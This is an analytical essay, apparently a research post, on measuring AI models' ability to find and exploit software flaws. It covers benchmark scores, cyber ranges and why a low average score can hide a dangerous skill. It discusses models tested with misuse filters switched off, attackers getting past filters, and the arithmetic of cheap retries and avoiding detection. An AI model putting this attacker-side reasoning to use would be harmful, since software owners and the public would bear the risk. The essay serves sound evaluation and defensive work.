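Some of this difference may not be due to ability. Five projects out of 240 could be chance, although 105 flaws out of 898 could not. The models also used different scaffolds, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Opus 4.6 did its freelance projects in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex, and the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised each result until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out. The critic generally improved results, so the freelance gain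 might have been smaller with identical scaffolds. In ExploitGym, too, each model used its own company's scaffold.

Safeguards are a bigger problem for the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the models with the companies' safety filters switched off. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of its attempts before it used any tools. The exploit scores therefore apply to people who have special access or can get around the filters. The freelance scores are closer to what an ordinary customer would get.

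A model's habits can also affect its score. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws in ExploitGym, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even without filters. A low score on a dangerous skill may reflect caution or a lack of persistence, which a different prompt might change.

The tests also differ in difficulty, as Mythos Preview's results show. It succeeded on 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym, on 51% of those in ExploitBench and in 73% of its attempts at the expert challenges. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It exploited all 12 within eight attempts at each. The same model can therefore look poor or perfect at attacking software, depending on the test. Scores of 16% on freelance projects and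 17% on ExploitGym would not mean that a model was equally good at both.

Unequal difficulty also affects the comparison of gains. Many exploits require the same few difficult steps, so a model that learns one of them may suddenly succeed on a large number of flaws. Cheng and colleagues call escaping the V8 sandbox a "capability cliff" for this reason. Freelance projects range from music to architecture, and learning to draw a better floor plan does not help a model compose a soundtrack. We should therefore expect jumps in the exploit score and slower growth in the freelance score, even if the underlying improvements are similar in size.

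Between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the freelance score grew proportionally faster than the ExploitGym score. It grew by a factor of 2.5, from 6.3% to 15.8%, while the ExploitGym score slightly more than doubled, from 13.4% to 28.4%. This comparison is also imperfect. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three times GPT-5.5's limit, because Fable's prices are higher. The ExploitGym figure for Fable comes from OpenAI, which used results for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. The time limits may have differed too. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the eightfold rise from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 as typical.

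OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores for four newer models on Agents' Last Exam, ExploitGym and the Intelligence Index, a measure of overall ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | Intelligence Index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 61.2 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 60.9 | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 62.1 | 28.4% |
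| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 63.1 | 22.0% |

The four models score within about two points of each other on the Intelligence Index, but Astra's ExploitGym score is almost twice that of Opus 5. Opus 5 has the highest score on the index and the second highest on Agents' Last Exam, but the lowest on ExploitGym. Fable 5 scores lower than Opus 5 on both general measures but higher on ExploitGym.

These figures come from OpenAI, which was comparing its own models with a competitor's. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit on ExploitGym for Astra and Sol, though it says this made little difference because both models are fast. If Opus 5 had more of its safeguards in place than the version of Fable 5 in the table, that could explain some of the gap between them. The scores for Agents' Last Exam can be compared only with one another. Snorkel AI reports a different score for Astra, 42.6%, so the two organisations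 probably used different versions of the test or scored it differently.

Even with these reservations, one model can perform very differently on the two kinds of work. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects but scored 78% on *ExploitBench*, according to LLM Stats. Earlier cyber tests were less useful for finding differences between models because many had become too easy for the best ones, as Epoch AI noted when comparing models on its cyber capability index.

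### A low average and one working exploit

Mythos Preview failed on 741 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, so it fits the description of an unreliable agent. Whether that failure rate is reassuring depends on what someone needs the agent to do.

The average understates what the model can do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results don't show whether a model that failed would fail again. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs, which can show this.

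Two hours was also too short for some tasks. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Different models also succeed on different flaws. Across all their experiments, including the longer runs, Wang and colleagues counted 239 flaws that at least one model had exploited.

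A person who needs one exploit can usually choose among several flaws. Suppose an attacker picks ten at random from ExploitGym and gives each to Mythos Preview. The chance of at least one working exploit is 1 − (1 − 157/898)^10, or about 85%. With defences on, the success rate per flaw falls to 5%, but the chance of at least one success in ten is still about 40%. For Opus 4.6, the chance is 16% without defences and zero with them. A choice of targets therefore helps an attacker a great deal, but only if the agent has some real chance of success on a single flaw.

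Failed attempts are also cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including the tasks it failed. That is about $31,000 for the whole benchmark, or roughly $260 for each of the model's 120 working exploits. Opus 4.6 cost less per task but succeeded so rarely that each working exploit cost about $1,300. These figures exclude any human work needed to choose the flaws and adapt the exploits to real targets, and they come from tests with defences off.

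Even a far lower success rate can be alarming. Carlini and colleagues had models search for inputs that would crash open-source software, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. On ten targets, all with the latest security fixes, Mythos Preview gained full control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview's success rate was about one in 700 runs, which rounds to 0%.

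The average is more relevant to an attacker who must exploit one particular flaw, such as a weakness in a single bank's software, and cannot switch to one of the 157 that Mythos Preview managed to exploit. It is still a poor guide to that attacker's chances, because the model may exploit the flaw every time or be unable to exploit it at all.

An agent that usually fails can still write a reliable exploit. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended partly on luck. Lee had once discussed a similar approach with the person who wrote one of those exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues note that buyers of exploits value this reliability because an attacker may get only one chance to use them.

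## Does overall performance predict a dangerous skill?

An agent's average score can mathematically limit how well it did on any dangerous tasks in the test, but this limit gives almost no reassurance. The average can also be a clue to skills the test left out, because models that do well at one kind of work tend to do well at others. However, this tendency is too loose to establish what a particular model can do.

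### What a mean score implies

Suppose that dangerous tasks make up a share w of a test, and that an agent succeeds at a share s of them and a share r of everything else. Its mean score is m = ws + (1 − w)r. For a given mean, s is highest if the agent fails at everything else, so s cannot exceed m/w, or 100% if m/w is larger than that. It is lowest if the agent succeeds at everything else, so s is at least 1 − (1 − m)/w, or zero if that is negative. If 2% of the tasks are dangerous, the limits are:

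| Mean score | Lowest possible success on dangerous tasks | Highest possible success on dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 50% |
| 16% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 50% | 100% |

An agent with a mean of 16%, about what Claude Fable 5 scored on freelance projects, could succeed at every dangerous task and still fail at 86% of the rest. The mean limits the success rate on dangerous tasks only when the mean is below w, the share of the total score that those tasks account for, which is 2% here. An agent could also score 95% and fail every dangerous task, because those tasks account for only two points out of 100.

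Changes in a dangerous skill are easy to miss for the same reason. An agent that went from failing all the dangerous tasks to passing all of them would gain two points overall. That is less than the 95% margin of error, which is about 4.6 points either way for a score of 16% on a test of 240 tasks.

These limits hold regardless of how skills are correlated. An agent that wrote browser exploits and failed at everything else would be very odd, but it is mathematically possible. Most tests of ordinary work also include few or no dangerous tasks, and if a test includes none, its mean sets no limit on dangerous skill. Anyone who infers low risk from a low average therefore relies on evidence that skills rise and fall together.

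### How closely skills rise and fall together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor of intelligence. Researchers look for a similar factor in AI models. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns to have the same mean and spread. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If all its weights are positive, models that score highly on it tend to do better on all the benchmarks, so it looks like general ability.

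The first principal component's share of the variation in scores depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of n benchmarks had the same correlation ρ, the share would be (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For twelve benchmarks, a correlation of 0.79 gives 81%, while a correlation of zero gives 8%.

Real scores come close to the first of these figures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks using results that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data included 96 complete sets of scores, some from the same model at different reasoning settings. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial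 Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a different collection of benchmarks. A much weaker second component was higher for models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

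Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.68, a model one standard deviation below average on one benchmark would still have about an 18% chance of being above average on the other.

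Some of the agreement only reflects progress over time, since a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. Zhu therefore subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date would predict. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. But evaluators mostly need to compare a new model with others of about the same age, where a general factor is likely to help least.

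The best evidence for relying on averages is a prediction test in the same study. Zhu hid models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple mean of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a more detailed profile of each model explained 81%. An average can therefore predict performance well on work it does not include. However, none of the twelve benchmarks tests exploit writing, and predictions from the mean were typically off by almost half a standard deviation.

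The reason scores rise together also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, although Epoch AI's analyst considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent one.

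In a contingent world, a low average is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than it would be in the other world. Someone could pay to improve only the model's hacking, and its average would barely change. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its general index that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

### An index of cyber skill

That general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. For a model of capability C and a benchmark of difficulty D, the formula predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known results, so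 a model can get a rating without being tested on every benchmark.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, a difference that equals about six weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error. Yet GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws in ExploitGym, while Opus 4.6 exploited only 15.

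In June 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for cyber skill. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Epoch had to make some judgement calls, such as treating 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because the benchmark's creators had estimated privately that only 60–70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code. Any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results.

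Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Extending the trend would have put skill like Mythos Preview's at about November 2026, but Anthropic announced the model in April.

Some observers thought the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to reveal the difference between the models.

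In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index therefore cannot show whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over the years, but it can show a sudden jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has independent evidence of such a jump. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI does not know whether a new, faster trend has begun.

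### General gains and a sudden jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. Outsiders cannot check this account, but if it is right, exploit writing is related to the abilities that broad averages measure.

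The leap in cyber skill seems to have come with an unusually large gain in general ability. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own version of the general index, which covers about 300 models and uses mostly internal benchmarks. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that progress became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to the model, depending on where the analysts place the start of the faster period. The model's own score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

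The public index shows less evidence of a general leap. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, scored 162.5 when it came out in June. Epoch AI describes the best models' progress since late 2024 as a straight line.

Exploit writing improved far more abruptly than either index would suggest. Only a month before presenting Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In their internal tests, its success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero.

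Steady improvement can produce a jump like this because errors compound. If an exploit takes 20 independent steps and the success rate on each rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing it rises from about 1% to 36%. A benchmark of single steps would show a 15-point gain, which gives little idea of how much exploit writing has improved.

The gains may also not have been fully general. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude do better on programming benchmarks than their overall scores would predict. Programming is much more like writing exploits than most tasks in a broad average are. A rise in programming scores might therefore be a better warning of exploit-writing skill than a rise in an average that also covers floor plans and music, although nobody has compared the two.

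### Finding flaws and the case of curl

Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain at finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, every public benchmark of that skill is too easy to separate the best models, so the evidence comes from real software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners and Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

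Sceptics often cite curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. It is installed on billions of devices, and its developers have checked it unusually thoroughly. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had used Mythos to scan 178,000 lines of its code (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg, 2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's account counts all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real.

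Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and said he had no evidence that it was significantly better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos may do better on other software. The scan did not test exploit writing, where the evidence for a large improvement is strongest.

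Despite the short list, curl still had more than a few flaws. When Stenberg wrote *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) later that month, the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, one of which came from the Mythos scan. Security researchers, many of them using AI, were sending more than one report a day.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Skill at writing exploits helps, because exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real.

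Even flaw finding involves several skills. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks 17 configurations by the share of known flaws they found of one type, which can give a website's users access to other people's data. Mythos came 15th. The exact rank means little, because Semgrep, which sells security software, graded Mythos by a different method from the rest, and Mythos was running in a product that looks for many types of flaw. Still, a model with outstanding exploit skills may be ordinary at related work.

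### Small models and famous flaws

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tests whether small, cheap models are poor at cybersecurity, as they would be if cyber skill simply followed general ability. Fort ran the test for AISLE, a start-up whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. He took two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open models, which anyone can download and run.

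All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, or fragments of text. The flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much subtler, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fully explained it. Qwen3 32B had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, but it described the OpenBSD code as robust.

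Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looked unsafe but was not. Several small models recognised this, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, although it had done best on the hardest flaw.

Fort concludes that cyber skill does not rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price, and that no model is best at every security task. He argues that the system around a model, which chooses what to examine and checks the results, matters more than the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

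GPT-OSS-120b scores 140.7 on Epoch AI's general index, about a year's progress behind Opus 4.6. Despite this low overall score, it analysed a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models came from different companies that had trained them in different ways, and each model had only one attempt in the main tests of the two flaws. With so few tasks, some changes in the ranking could easily be due to chance.

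Readers raised more basic objections in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion of the experiment. They pointed out that Fort had already done much of the searching by selecting the code. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs. Fort had also given the models background about the FreeBSD code, including where some of its data came from.

False positives were also a problem. After a critic showed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. At that rate, a model checking a program with 1,000 functions and one flaw would raise about 667 alarms, only one of which would be real. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary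 code, which looks less like a known flaw than corrected code does, but someone would still have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

Other companies tried to repeat the work with less help and got different results. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None identified the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts each. Using its own set-up, Vidoc Security found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce both flaws and GPT-5.4 could reproduce the FreeBSD one. In *System Over Model*, AISLE answered the objection about selected code by running small models across an entire codebase. The models found the FreeBSD flaw again, but it was the easier of the two. All three companies sell security products or services. The differences between their results suggest that a model's apparent skill depends heavily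 on the software and instructions around it.

Fort's tests show that a model with a modest overall score can be good at one part of an attack. That may be enough for an attacker who has another model, or a human expert, to do the rest. None of this shows that a small model can carry out an attack. The models in Fort's experiment discussed how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw but did not build or run anything, and Fort states that the tests do not show that open models could find and weaponise it unaided.

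### What an average can tell an evaluator

An average is most useful as a warning. A large rise in general ability, especially in programming, is a good reason to repeat every test of dangerous skills, because results from the previous model may no longer apply. Some of these warnings will overstate the danger, but testing a model that turns out to be weaker wastes little effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost level on Epoch AI's general index, at 161.6 and 161.1, but Opus 5 scored 22% on ExploitGym and Sol scored 30%.

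A low average is some evidence that a model is safe when the model is far behind the best ones. A general-purpose model several years behind is poor at most things, so it would be surprising if it could write browser exploits. The same inference doesn't hold for a model trained specifically for hacking, or for a single part of an attack, such as recognising a flaw. When models are released a few months apart, a lower average is almost no evidence of which is more dangerous.

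Evaluators can make an average more informative about dangerous skills by increasing the share of dangerous tasks on the test. If every task is dangerous, w is 1 and both limits on s equal the mean, so the score directly measures success on those tasks. Even then, a model can fail nearly all of the tasks and still be dangerous if they are harder than what an attacker needs to do.

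## Why can an agent that usually fails still write working exploits?

An agent that usually fails can still write working exploits because it can fail many times with little consequence and needs to succeed only once. A program can check which attempts worked, many copies of the agent can work at once, and failed attempts on a private copy of the target don't alert anyone. A working exploit is also a finished piece of software, so an attacker can reuse it without needing the agent to succeed again.

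### Checking an exploit automatically

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, and ran each agent ten times. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, and most of the challenges took them less than an hour. A run of 30 million tokens, the usual limit, cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

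A test of an exploit only has to check whether the forbidden action happened. In some scenarios, the exploit had to make QuickJS start another program, which QuickJS normally cannot do. Heelan's test waited for a signal that only this other program could send. If the signal arrived, the exploit had worked, and nobody had to read the exploit's code or trust the agent's description of it.

Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's capacity to do it is limited only by the number of tokens it can pay for. The agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and be capable enough that extra tokens let it explore new possibilities. There must also be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check its solutions. Heelan considers exploit writing the ideal case. He recommends assuming that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks will soon be limited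 by its token supply rather than the number of hackers it employs.

Heelan had much better evidence for the first half of that forecast than for the second. heise online's *AI and Security* praised the study because he documented his method and published his prompts and tools, so others can repeat it. But QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan wrote in January that nobody could be sure agents would be able to exploit those until someone paid to try. By April, Mythos Preview was writing exploits for Firefox, though with the browser's sandbox left out.

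Some kinds of flaw are as easy to check as exploits. Many serious flaws involve a program using memory it should not touch, and a standard tool detects this when it happens. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, using this tool, found 112 such flaws in Firefox, all of them real.

### The value of another attempt

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) is p^k. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, those chances are 97% and about 6 in a million. The agent would be useless for a job that had to go right ten times in a row, but it would almost certainly produce at least one working exploit in ten attempts.

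An agent that rarely succeeds can still produce working exploits if attempts are cheap. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so at $5 an attempt this agent would produce an exploit for about $500. Halving the cost of an attempt lowers that figure as much as doubling the success rate does.

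These formulas apply to one task with a fixed chance of success. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and putting it into the formulas can give badly wrong answers. Here are three agents that all score 30% on average:

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 30% | 83% | 0.05% |
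| 100% on 30% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last agent gains nothing from repetition because it solves a task the first time or not at all. Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5 averaged about 50% on the METR tasks described earlier, which would imply a pass@10 of 99.9% if they were all equally hard for it. But it failed every attempt on about a third of them, so with ten attempts at each it would solve only about two thirds, unless it had a small chance of solving some of the tasks it always failed.

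Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Carlini and colleagues write that it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. It did much better with flaws that require an account on the machine. Given a list of 100 known kernel flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for those 40 succeeded.

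An attacker whose agent is stuck therefore does better by switching targets than by retrying. With the last agent in the table, ten attempts at one randomly chosen task produce at least one success 30% of the time, while one attempt at each of ten different tasks does so 97% of the time.

Evaluators can tell these agents apart by running every task several times. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They measured "reach", the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs, separately from reliability, the share of runs in which it solved those tasks. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, newer models improved on both. The two-run rule excludes lucky successes, which makes sense for measuring progress, but a single lucky success could be enough for an attacker.

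### Failures that end the search

A failed attempt can end the attacker's campaign. The earlier formula for plans that allow one attempt becomes simpler if d is the chance that any given attempt fails and ends the campaign, instead of the share of failures that end it. An attempt that neither succeeds nor ends the campaign leaves the attacker where they started, so the chance of eventual success is S = p + (1 − p − d)S, which simplifies to S = p/(p + d).

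For an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0% | Near certainty, given enough attempts |

An agent's chance of succeeding before it is caught depends only on the ratio of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to d, the chance that the defender catches it. If the agent's success rate doubles, the defender can cancel the gain by doubling the chance of catching each attempt. When the attacker practises on a private copy of the target, the defender can't catch any attempts, so d is zero.

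Heelan similarly distinguishes writing an exploit, which an agent can do offline before using it, from breaking in, moving between computers, keeping access and stealing data. Those tasks all involve some searching inside the victim's real network, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out and expose the whole operation. Heelan thinks his experiments provide much less evidence about these tasks, though he would be surprised if AI could not learn to do them.

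An unreliable agent can produce a reliable exploit by working offline. Suppose an agent needs a hundred attempts on average to write an exploit, and the finished exploit works against 95% of real targets. An attacker who develops the exploit privately has a 95% chance of success on the first live attempt. If the agent instead improvises on the live target, with a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending the campaign on each attempt, its overall chance of success is about 9%.

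Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, the job of keeping companies' live systems running, for signs that agents can cope with irreversible mistakes. Like hackers, these engineers work where one wrong action, such as deleting the main database, can be disastrous. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the job. If companies start selling agents that can do it, he reasons, the same models could probably automate more of what hackers do inside a network.

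### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD is an example of a task in which a failed attempt has little consequence. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Each agent then focused on a different file, working offline in a sealed environment that contained a copy of the software and its source code. Finally, another copy of the model filtered out reports of trivial findings.

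The most serious flaw found in a thousand runs was the 27-year-old one that Fort later gave to small models. It would let an attacker remotely crash OpenBSD machines. A crash is less serious than running the attacker's own code, so this was a success at finding flaws, not at writing a full exploit.

The search cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Someone who wanted that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was probably a few hundred dollars.

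The thousand runs that produced one major discovery were not equal attempts at one task, so 0.1% is a misleading success rate. An agent may have had a good chance of finding this flaw if it was working on the right file, but almost no chance otherwise. The many runs helped mainly because they covered a lot of code. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about FreeBSD, where the model found a 17-year-old flaw. They think agents are cheap enough to examine even the files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

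The search also cost more than the winning run on Heelan's hardest challenge. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours for about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he estimates the total cost was closer to $150.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Writing an exploit is only part of an attack. The AI Security Institute built a cyber range (a simulated computer network) called "The Last Ones" to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

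In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

How capable the model looks depends on how its ten attempts are scored. It completed 69% of the steps but only 30% of the attacks, and an agent with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). The pass@10 formula suits this test better than it suits a benchmark average, because every attempt was at the same task. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% pass@10 would be only about 50%.

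The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so d was zero. If every failure ended the campaign, the chance of success against one such network would stay at 30%.

These results are for an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a later version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three to six could easily be chance, but the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete that range. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

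Newer models have overcome this unreliability on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a network configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

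"Usually fails" no longer describes these models on this task, although twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The results also resemble those of the last agent in the table above. Sol never succeeded while its successors always did, and there is no sign that a few more attempts would have helped Sol. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zorz.

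### Longer attempts and larger budgets

An attacker can spend money on more attempts or on longer ones, and the choice can determine whether any of them succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore have failed, but three of 33 million might have succeeded. A long attempt gives an agent time to explore and correct its mistakes, while a new attempt lets it escape from a bad start. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between several attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in which the agent's actions change its surroundings, as they do in most hacking.

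Models also appear more capable when they have larger token budgets. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. A model that fails a test with a small budget can therefore still succeed for an attacker who lets it use more tokens.

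However, each further gain of the same size takes more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 1 million to 32 million tokens would add 25 points, but adding another 25 would require a total budget of about a billion tokens.

It is unclear how long agents keep improving as they use more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's two original ranges and found no plateau. The early version of Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens, with an average that was high but short of completion. Its unsuccessful runs had presumably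 got stuck, in which case it would have been better to spend the money on new runs than on continuing those.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, found plateaus among models from every period it examined. It also estimates that a weaker model needs about 25 times as much computing power during use to match a model trained with ten times as much. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a weaker model, but only by using much more computing power.

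### When nobody can pick out the good attempt

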